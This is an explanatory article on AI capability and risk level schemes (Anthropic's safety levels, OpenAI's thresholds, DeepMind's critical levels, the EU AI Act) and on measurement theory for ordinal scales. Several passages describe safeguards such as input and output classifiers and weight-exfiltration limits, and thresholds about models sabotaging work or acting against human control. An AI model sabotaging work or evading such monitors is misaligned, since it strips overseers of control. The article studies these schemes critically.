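# Tiered capability and risk levels for AI: valid measurement or false precision?

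## What AI level schemes say and what they are used for

AI companies, governments and researchers use level schemes, which sort AI systems into ordered categories, usually labelled with a number or a short name, such as AI Safety Level 3, Critical, high-risk or Expert. A system's category can determine how tightly a company guards it, what legal duties its seller has, and how capable or dangerous the public believes it is. Critics suspect these schemes of false precision, meaning that they state more than the evidence allows. Defenders reply that a coarse category fixed in advance is still better than a new argument each time a company wants to release a product. Level schemes are much older than modern AI, and two of them have decades of data behind them. These are the technology readiness levels (TRLs) that NASA uses for space technology, and the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which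 rates how disciplined an organisation's software processes are.

### One decision, two levels

In May 2025 Anthropic released two Claude models together, with different protections. According to its *System Card* (2025), it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard to Claude Opus 4 and ASL-2, the standard for every earlier Claude model, to Claude Sonnet 4.

ASL-3 protections were much stronger in practice than those under ASL-2. Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 added classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapons-related material in real time. It also added more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly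 at sophisticated non-state attackers. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the secure computing environment. Because a large model's weights take up a lot of space, stealing them would take a long time, and the unusual traffic would reveal the theft.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team first tested snapshots of each model from different points in training. It ran automated tests and trials with human participants, and outside experts tried to get dangerous help from the models. Another internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised the resulting report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then chose the level.

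Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 without having found that the model needed them. Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 4 on tasks about acquiring viruses, and several outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from anything they had tested before. But Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the relevant threshold for CBRN weapons. It could rule that out for Sonnet 4, but no longer for Opus 4. The company's rules required the stronger safeguards for any model that reached the threshold and for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. The "3" therefore reflected a cautious decision under uncertainty, since Anthropic had not measured Opus 4 as one level more dangerous than Sonnet 4.

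### Safeguards and the thresholds that trigger them

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on biosafety levels, which grade laboratories. A biosafety level 3 laboratory, for example, has controlled entry and filtered exhaust air. Biologists grade pathogens separately, by risk group, and use a pathogen's danger to help decide which laboratory it needs. Anthropic's original levels, from September 2023, blurred this distinction by using "ASL" for both models and safeguards. In October 2024 it narrowed the term to groups of safeguards, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It measured models against separate capability thresholds, each of which describes an ability that triggers stronger safeguards once a model has it.

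This is an if-then rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) states it in risk management terms, using measurable stand-ins for how much risk there is (a "key risk indicator") and how well the protections work (a "key control indicator"). If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one. The two halves of the rule can fail independently. A company can judge the model's ability correctly and still install protections that are too weak, or it can install excellent protections around a model that never needed them, which may be what happened with Opus 4.

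The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It keeps ASLs only as labels for protections that the company already maintains. For more capable future models, Anthropic found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" and now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The company had already written in its March 2025 changelog that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

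A table of four thresholds remains. A model crosses the threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for such models. The threshold for novel weapons covers models that could help a well-funded team develop weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting effects on the odds of a catastrophe. This threshold depends on how people use a model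 as well as on what the model can do.

The last of the four, automated research and development, is the most precisely defined on paper. Anthropic will regard a model as having crossed this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Anthropic will also regard it as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling the pace means making two normal years of progress in one. If companies normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit, a normal year brings a ninefold gain. Gains multiply, so a year at twice the pace brings a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. After the February 2026 version came out, readers pointed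 out that its wording could mean a doubling of overall AI progress or of researchers' productivity. These are different, because researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily make the field advance twice as fast. In April, Anthropic (2026) settled on overall progress.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the "Levels of AGI" and the EU

OpenAI's scheme began in December 2023 with four grades of risk: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI scored a model before and after adding protections, and based its release rule on the second score. Only models at medium or below could be released to customers, and only models at high or below could be developed further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the policy, reduced the grades to two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and applied them in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.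 High means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing it. Critical means that a model could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development too.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* restates two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical in cybersecurity. The first is that the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September 2026 it designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model, and it released Astra that month with extra restrictions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical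 Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that these included stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model.

OpenAI's 2026 designation describes a model's ability, regardless of the protections around it. The same word had a different meaning in the 2023 rules, where a critical score measured the risk that remained after protections and barred even further development of the model. The definitions may soon change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

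Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels, which are levels of ability at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures against it. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines them for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research, and adds a more tentative treatment of models that might work against human control. Most of the misuse areas have only one level. Machine-learning research has two, one for speeding up AI progress and one for automating the work of research teams. Because abilities can grow between rounds of testing, the company also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels.

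"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes classifying AI systems by depth of performance and breadth. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can do most of what people can do with their minds. Depth of performance compares a system with people who have the relevant skill, and breadth separates narrow systems, built for one task or a few, from general ones. Placing a system in one of these categories does not trigger any safeguards.

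| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | online crowdwork by humans |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | grammar checkers | none yet |
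| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | none yet |

The percentiles are less exact than they look, because using them for a general system requires someone to decide which tasks count, how many the system must pass and which adults to compare it with. Morris and colleagues left choosing a benchmark to later work. Their paper also has a separate set of levels for autonomy, the amount of control that people hand over to a system.

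The European Commission usually presents the EU's 2024 AI Act as a pyramid of four tiers. The top tier consists of practices that the law bans, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, which have duties on documentation, data quality and human oversight. The third covers systems with only transparency duties, and the fourth covers everything else. A system's tier depends mainly on its use. The same language model may fall in the lowest tier inside a video game and in the high-risk tier when an employer uses it to rank job applicants. The tiers also overlap, since a high-risk system that talks to people must meet the transparency duties too. General-purpose models have separate rules, which are stricter for models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation.

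### Three meanings of "level"

In these schemes, "level" can mean a description of a system, a set of required safeguards, or a legal category. "Expert" in the Levels of AGI and OpenAI's "Critical" are descriptions, which are true if the system has the stated ability and false otherwise. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards. One can ask whether the company has installed them and whether they are strong enough, but it makes little sense to call them true or false. "High-risk" under the AI Act is a legal category. A lawyer determines whether it applies by reading the statute, and a legislature may put border control and exam marking in the same tier without supposing that they are equally dangerous.

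Evidence about a level has to address what that level means. A study of how accurately testers estimate a model's skill in biology is directly relevant to a capability threshold. It is relevant to ASL-3 only through the rule that links the threshold to ASL-3, and it is barely relevant to the EU's high-risk tier.

People confuse these meanings in public discussion. They speak of "an ASL-3 model" as if the level were a property of the model, like its size, although Anthropic dropped this usage in 2024. The law is adding to the confusion, because thresholds that companies wrote for their own use can now have legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB-53 requires large AI developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. In the EU,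 companies can show compliance with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by signing a code of practice, under which they give such frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk is acceptable, and thresholds often depended on words like "severe" with no measurable condition. The scores are partly a matter of judgment, and they rate what the companies have written, which may differ from what the companies do.

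### Two older schemes

NASA began developing technology readiness levels (TRLs) in the 1970s and settled on nine. Mission planners needed a common way to describe how mature a new technology was, so that they would not build a spacecraft around a part that worked only in a laboratory. At TRL 1, researchers have observed and reported the basic principles. At TRL 2 they have formulated an application, and at TRL 3 they have shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function works. Components pass tests in a laboratory at TRL 4 and in a relevant environment, such as a vacuum chamber, at TRL 5. A prototype works in a relevant environment at TRL 6 and in space at TRL 7. The finished system has qualified for flight at TRL 8 and has flown successfully on a mission at TRL 9. The scale measures how far a technology has been demonstrated, with little regard for its quality, so a mediocre sensor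 that has flown is at TRL 9 while a brilliant one still in the laboratory is at TRL 4. *Appendix VIII*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, describes TRLs as the most common measure for communicating readiness and notes that some organisations have adapted the definitions to their own products.

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Capability Maturity Model from the late 1980s onwards. The US Department of Defense was buying software that arrived late, over budget and full of faults, and it wanted to know before signing a contract which suppliers could deliver. The model therefore rates organisations rather than their products. At level 1, Initial, success depends on the efforts of individuals. At level 2, Repeatable, managers plan and track projects well enough to repeat an earlier success on similar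 work. At level 3, Defined, the organisation has a standard process that all its projects use. At level 4, Managed, it collects detailed measurements of process and product, and at level 5, Optimizing, it uses them to keep improving. Each level above the first has "key process areas", such as requirements management at level 2, and an organisation must satisfy all those at its level and below. An organisation that excels in every level 3 area but neglects a single level 2 area stays at level 1. CMMI replaced the model in the early 2000s and kept the five levels, with some changes of name.

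TRLs resemble a capability threshold in that an assessor compares a technology with a written description. The CMM is closer to the company frameworks in another way, because suppliers knew that their rating could decide whether they won a contract.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Since the 1940s, measurement theorists have commonly distinguished four types of scale, which differ in how much information their numbers carry. On a nominal scale, numbers are only names, like bus route numbers. On an ordinal scale, numbers give only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who finished ahead of whom but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences in number mean equal differences in the thing measured. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same step as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point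 of water. A ratio scale has a true zero, so a four-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a two-kilogram one.

TRLs, CMM levels and the depth levels of AGI are ordinal scales at best. Anthropic's current table has two ordered thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but it doesn't rank sabotage above or below novel weapons, so the table as a whole is closer to a list of unranked categories.

Most properties worth grading cannot be observed directly. A property that a measure is meant to capture but that nobody can observe is called a construct. Physical fitness is a construct, which people infer from a resting pulse or the time someone takes to run five kilometres. An AI model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon is also a construct. Companies cannot let a novice make a weapon to test this ability, so testers use substitutes, such as written questions about virology or trials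 of uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it.

Reliability is how consistently repeated measurement gives the same result. Validity is how well evidence supports the meaning and use given to a score. A measure can be reliable without being valid. If you measure the shoe sizes of a class of adults ten times, the figures will barely change, but they will be useless for ranking the class by skill in French. Validity also depends on how a score is used. A pass in a driving test is good evidence that someone can cope with ordinary traffic but poor evidence that they would win a race.

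A cut score is the point on a scale at which one category ends and the next begins. Doctors often treat 38 degrees as the start of a fever, although a patient at 37.9 is hardly different from one at 38.0 and an ordinary thermometer may not tell them apart. The problem is greatest for cases near the line, where frontier models have been. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) admitted that its pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not a strong argument that it was high. In AI schemes the cut score is often a word, such as "significantly" in Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons or "many" in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

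### Five tests for a level scheme

Whether a set of levels measures anything depends on five questions, and a scheme can pass some and fail others.

The levels should be ordered so that a higher level always means more of the property. The CMM is based on the claim that organisations learn to plan projects before they learn to control them statistically. If many organisations had the habits of level 4 but lacked those of level 2, the numbering would be a convention and would not describe how organisations develop.

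A single number is a fair summary only if the scale measures a single underlying property. Anthropic's tests in 2025 give some reason to doubt that it does. Some model snapshots did better on CBRN weapons, others on cyberattacks or autonomous work. To be cautious, Anthropic combined scores from different snapshots into one report for the people choosing the level. That is sensible as a safety margin, but the combined profile may not match any single model.

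An assessor assigns a level using a rubric, the written criteria for each category. Interrater agreement is how often independent assessors assign the same level, usually corrected for matches expected by chance. Without such agreement, a level reflects the assessor as much as the system. Experts can differ on AI thresholds even with wide access to the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

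One test of a level scheme is whether its levels predict outcomes. Projects that rely on technology at a low technology readiness level should run late more often, and suppliers at a high Capability Maturity Model level should deliver fewer faults. For AI thresholds, the corresponding outcome is a catastrophe, which will not occur if the safeguards work, so the most direct evidence will be missing. Researchers have to look at more immediate outcomes, such as what people manage to do with a model in a controlled trial.

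A scale that works well in a study, where nothing depends on the result, may work badly once a contract or product launch depends on it. Anthropic wrote the threshold for Opus 4, ran much of the testing, chose the level and sold the model. It chose the higher, more expensive level when the evidence was unclear, but one cautious choice is weak evidence of what a company will do when the higher level would delay a release by months.

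## What can and cannot be calculated from ordered levels

Averaging levels can mislead because level numbers give only the order of the categories. This problem arises when managers want one figure for a spacecraft or warship that contains many technologies, each with its own technology readiness level (TRL). It also arises when AI researchers have graded each of a model's failures for severity and want a single safety score.

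### Which conclusions survive a change of numbers

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist Stevens proposed the rule that introductory statistics courses still teach. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether a sensation such as loudness could be measured, and its members could not agree on what "measurement" meant. Stevens suggested asking how far one could change the numbers without losing information. For example, *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate units of length. A conclusion about length should therefore not depend on which unit is used. Measurement theorists call changes that lose no information permissible transformations, and each type of scale has its own.

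| Scale | Permissible transformation | Statistic that becomes usable |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any relabelling that keeps different things different | most common category |
| Ordinal | any relabelling that keeps the order | median |
| Interval | multiply by a positive constant and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit | mean |
| Ratio | multiply by a positive constant, as in converting kilograms to pounds | standard deviation as a share of the mean |

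A conclusion drawn from an ordinal scale is valid only if it holds under every relabelling that keeps the order. Suppose system A has components at levels 9 and 1, and system B has components at levels 5 and 4. The means are 5 and 4.5, so A looks more advanced. Now suppose the scale's designers had numbered the same four categories 1, 6, 7 and 9 instead of 1, 4, 5 and 9. The order and the systems are unchanged, but B's mean is now 6.5 while A's is still 5, so B looks more advanced.

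B comes out ahead whenever the gap between the categories first called 1 and 4 is bigger than the gap between those first called 5 and 9, but an ordinal scale doesn't measure the size of those gaps. A system with components at 9 and 5 beats B under any numbering that preserves the order, because its better component ranks above B's better one and its worse component ranks above B's worse one. The ranking can reverse only when one system is ahead on the better component and behind on the worse one.

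Stevens called averages of ordinal data "illegal" but did not want to ban them. He allowed them a "pragmatic sanction" because they often led to useful results, but warned that they are wrong to the extent that the gaps between levels are unequal.

### The dispute over the rule

In 1953 the psychometrician Frederic Lord attacked Stevens's rule with a story, which *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) retells. A retired professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine, and the freshmen complain that theirs are too low. Shirt numbers are nominal because they only tell players apart, so under the rule their mean is worthless. A statistician calculates it anyway, arguing that "the numbers don't remember where they came from", a line quoted in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, one of the replies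 to Lord. The freshmen's mean is far lower than chance would allow, and the professor sensibly concludes that someone has tampered with the machine.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom answer that the statistician was measuring the machine. The mean shows how far the machine is biased towards low numbers, though it is uninformative about the players, and they argue that this bias lies on an interval scale. The same reasoning applies to TRLs. If two assessors rate the same fifty technologies and one has a much higher mean, that is evidence that they use the scale differently, but not of how much readier one technology is than another.

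Baker, Hardyck and Petrinovich made a more practical defence of averages in 1966, arguing that statistics the rule forbids usually lead to the same conclusion as those it permits. But exceptions are easy to construct. Zand Scholten and Borsboom point out that if a mathematics test only ranks children, squaring every score is permissible, yet boys might do significantly better than girls on the original scores but not on the squared ones.

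Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, is stricter than Stevens. He argues that researchers need evidence that a property is a quantity before they treat their numbers as measurements of it. An ordered property needs only a consistent relation of "more than", but a quantity must also have levels that add up, as lengths do when you lay two rods end to end. He says psychologists have assumed that abilities and attitudes are quantities without testing it. Some reply that they do test it, by checking whether statistical models based on that assumption fit the data. Michell answers that test designers usually discard the questions that fit badly, so a good fit proves little. He wants a theory that explains, for example, why one question should take twice as much ability as another.

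Some ordered properties may not come in amounts. Michell (2012) gives the example of prison security in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*. One prison might be more secure than a second because of its walls, and the second more secure than a third because of its staff. The prisons have an order, but the steps between them differ in kind.

The steps between TRLs appear to differ in kind. Getting from TRL 1 to TRL 2 takes an idea for an application, while getting from TRL 8 to TRL 9 takes a successful mission. Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, cites a warning in the US Department of Defense's own handbook that TRLs do not show how hard it will be to reach the next level. He adds that the effort of taking a sensor from level 5 to level 7 is unrelated to the effort of doing the same for a power system. If the steps do differ in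 kind, more data will never turn TRLs into an interval scale. Managers who need to know the size of a gap have to measure something else, such as the time or money needed to close it.

### The system readiness level

Kujawski criticized an index that does arithmetic on TRLs. Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2009) had a good reason for developing it in *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*. TRLs rate technologies one at a time, but systems often fail where two technologies meet. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter partly because, of two technologies that had passed separate evaluations, one used metric units and the other used English units.

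Sauser and colleagues rate each link between technologies on a nine-step scale of integration readiness levels (IRLs). At IRL 1, engineers have only identified an interface. At IRL 3, the two technologies can exchange data that both can interpret, which is the minimum for successful integration. At IRL 7, engineers have confirmed that the link meets its requirements, and at IRL 9, the link has worked on a mission.

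The system readiness level (SRL) combines the two scales in four steps:

1. Divide every TRL and IRL by 9. A technology's link to itself counts as 1, and a missing link counts as 0.
2. For each technology in turn, multiply the TRL of every technology in the system by the IRL of the link to it, and add up the results.
3. Divide each total by that technology's number of links, including the link to itself.
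4. Take the average across all the technologies.

Kujawski tried this on a system of three technologies with TRLs of 9, 6 and 6, which become 1, 0.67 and 0.67. The link between technologies 1 and 2 has an IRL of 1, the lowest level, which becomes 0.11. The link between 1 and 3 has an IRL of 9, which becomes 1, and the link between 2 and 3 has an IRL of 7, which becomes 0.78.

| Technology | Links multiplied by TRLs | Total | Divided by 3 |
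|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 × 1) + (0.11 × 0.67) + (1 × 0.67) | 1.74 | 0.58 |
| 2 | (0.11 × 1) + (1 × 0.67) + (0.78 × 0.67) | 1.30 | 0.43 |
| 3 | (1 × 1) + (0.78 × 0.67) + (1 × 0.67) | 2.19 | 0.73 |

The average of the last column is 0.58. In a second version, technologies 1 and 3 are not linked to each other. Technology 1 then has a total of 1.07, which divided by its two links gives 0.54, and technology 3 has a total of 1.19, which divided by its two links gives 0.59. Technology 2 stays at 0.43, and the average of the column falls to 0.52.

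Neither figure shows that one link barely exists. In the first version, a good link to a mature neighbour also raises technology 3's score to 0.73, above the 0.67 that its own TRL is worth.

Sauser and colleagues matched ranges of the index to phases of a defence project, with 0.60 to 0.79 for system development and 0.80 to 0.89 for production, though they were still checking these ranges in the field. If engineers raised everything in Kujawski's first system to level 9 except the bad link, which stayed at level 1, technologies 1 and 2 would score 0.70 each and technology 3 would score 1. The average would be 0.80, so the system would qualify for production even though two of its three parts could not exchange data. Kujawski warned of programmes that would go into production because of their index scores and then fail.

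The index has two faults. The first is that it treats ordered levels as quantities. Dividing by 9 makes a technology at TRL 6 two-thirds as ready as one at TRL 9, which would make sense only on a ratio scale. Renumbering the levels, even without reordering them, can also change which system scores higher. For example, a system whose three technologies are all at TRL 6 and whose links are all at IRL 7 scores 0.57, just below the 0.58 of Kujawski's first system, which is less even. If the designers had numbered the seventh integration level 8 and the eighth 8.5, the levels would be in the same order, but the even system would score 0.62 and Kujawski's 0.60.

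The other fault of an average is that it lets strength in one place make up for weakness in another, even when the measurements are perfect. Kujawski illustrates this with a passage about American mortgages from Michael Lewis's *The Big Short*. A pool of borrowers who all have a credit score of 615 is much less likely to suffer huge losses than a pool in which half have 550 and half have 680, though both pools average 615.

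### Counting levels and taking the lowest

Kujawski suggested two summaries that need no multiplication. The first is a table of how many technologies and links are at each level. For the version with a missing link, leaving out the empty levels, it looks like this:

| | Level 1 | Level 6 | Level 7 | Level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Links | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second is to report the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL, here 6 and 1. Both summaries still hold if the levels are relabelled in the same order, and both show the bad link immediately. The lowest level is a crude summary, however, because it is the same whether a system has one link at level 1 or ten, and it does not change when engineers improve anything above that level.

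Sauser and colleagues had anticipated the proposal to judge a system by its weakest part. They objected that managers would overlook technologies that were ahead of the rest, from which they could move money to those that were behind. They also advised against relying on the overall score alone. In their worked example, a navy system of 20 technologies with invented levels, the overall score is 0.76, but one technology at TRL 9 scores only 0.58 because both its links are at IRL 5. The low score helps identify the weak links, although a plain list of the levels would show them too. Sauser and colleagues admitted that their method resembled a student's grade point average, which also turns ordered grades into numbers.

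When Kujawski sent his criticisms to Brian Sauser in 2010, Sauser replied that the index was working well for all his customers and offered to put Kujawski in touch with them. Kujawski says he asked for the contact details and did not get them. Sauser (2016) later reported in *System Readiness Level* that rating technologies and the links between them led to insightful discussions within teams. Teams could get that benefit from the ratings alone, without multiplying them.

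Sauser's 2016 advice to users was more cautious than the original proposal. He told them to treat the index as an indicator of current readiness rather than a prediction, and to compare a system with its own past rather than with a different system. This avoids much of the problem, because if the design stays the same and no technology or link slips back, any progress raises the index, and the way the designers numbered the levels affects only the size of the rise.

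Kujawski's alternatives are also limited because they do not estimate cost or delay. In *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (2013), he called such qualitative methods valid but of "limited usefulness". He wanted projects to estimate their technical, cost and schedule risks directly.

Whatever their flaws, several level schemes already use rules that depend only on the order of the levels, not on the size of the gaps between them. Under the Capability Maturity Model, an organisation's weakest area sets its rating. Under the AI companies' capability thresholds, by contrast, one sufficiently dangerous ability is enough to trigger stronger safeguards, regardless of the model's other abilities.

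### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with grades of likelihood along one side and grades of severity along the other. Each cell has a colour, often green, yellow or red, that shows the overall risk. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), risk matrices are popular because they are simple and people can use them with little or no data.

The risk analyst Anthony Cox found serious mathematical problems with risk matrices. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than a tenth. They can give very different risks the same colour, or give the smaller of two risks the worse colour. When likely hazards tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe, a matrix can do worse than a random ranking. Hazards often follow this pattern, according to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains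 Cox's results.

Even a grid of four cells can rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood and severity are scored from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 is high. A hazard is green if both are low, yellow if one is high and red if both are high. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is green, and its expected loss (likelihood times severity) is 0.14. Another with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is yellow, but its expected loss is only 0.065. For both hazards, likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. If that is true of every hazard on the list, every green hazard has a larger expected loss than every yellow one, so a manager who deals with the yellow ones first will always put smaller expected losses ahead of larger ones.

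Cox's criticism differs from Kujawski's. Likelihood and loss are quantities, at least in principle, so one can compare a risk matrix with the right answer and find its mistakes. There may be no true amount of readiness to compare the SRL with.

Risk matrices work worst when common harms are mild and rare harms are severe, and AI hazards plausibly follow this pattern. Chatbots often give slightly bad advice, while help with a biological weapon would be rare and possibly catastrophic. A matrix that combines grades for likelihood and severity into a colour is therefore likely to put some AI risks in the wrong order. The companies' capability thresholds are not built this way, so this result does not apply to them directly, but they also give very different risks the same grade. For example, OpenAI's High rating in cybersecurity covers several models and does not show how far apart they are.

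### Severity grades in AI safety benchmarks

Designers of AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for harmful behaviour, often do arithmetic on the results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of these benchmarks. Of these, 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which count a rude reply the same as a dangerous one. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 relied on their designers' judgment or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

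Yu and colleagues also found that benchmarks often used ordinal severity scales, such as 1 to 5, without justifying a cardinal reading, in which the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Adding the grades together assumes a cardinal reading. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that quantitative risk analysis tools need variables whose scale type is known, and that AI evaluation rarely draws on measurement theory.

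Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying severity by likelihood, which requires cardinal numbers. For a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, they took a clinical scale with four levels, 0 to 3, and used expert judgment to convert the levels into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The choice of weights can decide which model looks safer. Suppose one model has six failures at level 1 and another has one failure at level 3. Adding the raw levels gives 6 and 3, so the first model looks worse. With the experts' weights, the totals are 0.6 and 1, so the second looks worse.

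The weights are still judgments, and other experts might choose different ones. But Yu and colleagues stated theirs, so a critic can replace them and see what changes. Adding up the raw levels also assigns weights, since it treats one failure at level 3 as equal to three at level 1, but few people who do it would notice they had made a choice.

### How often the numbering matters

Measurement theory can identify an invalid inference by showing that renumbering the levels in the same order would reverse it, but it cannot show how often such inferences lead to bad decisions. An average may still rank two systems correctly, and managers may ignore the average and look at the worst individual rating.

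If the levels were random, with no ties, about a third of pairs of two-component systems would involve a trade-off, so that some relabelling could reverse the order of their averages. The share rises to half with three components and to about nine in ten with twenty. Real levels are not random, and a project that is ahead on one component may well be ahead on the others, which would make trade-offs rarer. A trade-off also leads to a reversal only if the gaps between levels are uneven enough.

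The 1966 defence of averages is less reassuring for level schemes than for psychology, because Baker, Hardyck and Petrinovich were defending statistical tests, which usually compare groups of people, whereas a project manager may have only a handful of levels for a single system. Anyone with real assessments can check how much the numbering matters by recalculating the averages under many different numberings that keep the levels in order. The objection to averaging makes little practical difference to those systems if the ranking rarely changes, but frequent changes show that the original ranking came partly from the choice of numbers.

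## How an ordered scale is built and tested

Even a rule that uses only the order of levels, such as judging a system by its lowest rating, gives wrong answers if the order is wrong. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, check the order by collecting results from many people or organisations and seeing whether those that meet a difficult criterion also meet the easier ones.

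### Guttman's cumulative scale

The sociologist Louis Guttman described the strictest kind of ordered scale in the 1940s. On a Guttman scale, anyone who meets a harder criterion also meets every easier one. Weightlifting comes close, since a person who can lift 80 kilograms can almost certainly lift 60 and 40. On a perfect scale, knowing how many criteria a person meets is enough to know which ones.

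Suppose researchers test ten AI systems on four cybersecurity tasks. Task A is to explain a published software flaw, B is to exploit that flaw in a practice exercise, C is to find an unknown flaw in a small program, and D is to break into a well-defended network without help. Each system scores 1 for passing a task and 0 for failing it.

| System | A | B | C | D | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
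| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of errors in a row is the fewest results that would have to change for it to fit the order. System 7 found an unknown flaw but failed to exploit a known one, and changing either result would make its row fit. With 4 errors in 40 results, Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility is 1 − 4/40 = 0.90, the minimum he generally accepted for a scale.

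A coefficient of 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds, because results decided by coin toss would still average about 0.80. No row of four results is more than two changes away from a perfect row. Very easy and very hard criteria raise the coefficient further. Suppose nine of the ten systems pass A, nine pass B, one passes C and one passes D. Changing the four unusual results, of the 40 results in total, would give every system the same perfect row, 1100. The coefficient therefore cannot fall below 0.90, even if the four criteria are unrelated.

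### Rasch's model and its relatives

A Guttman scale leaves no room for luck or a careless mistake. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch replaced its certainties with probabilities. In his model, a system's chance of meeting a criterion depends only on the gap between the system's ability and the criterion's difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

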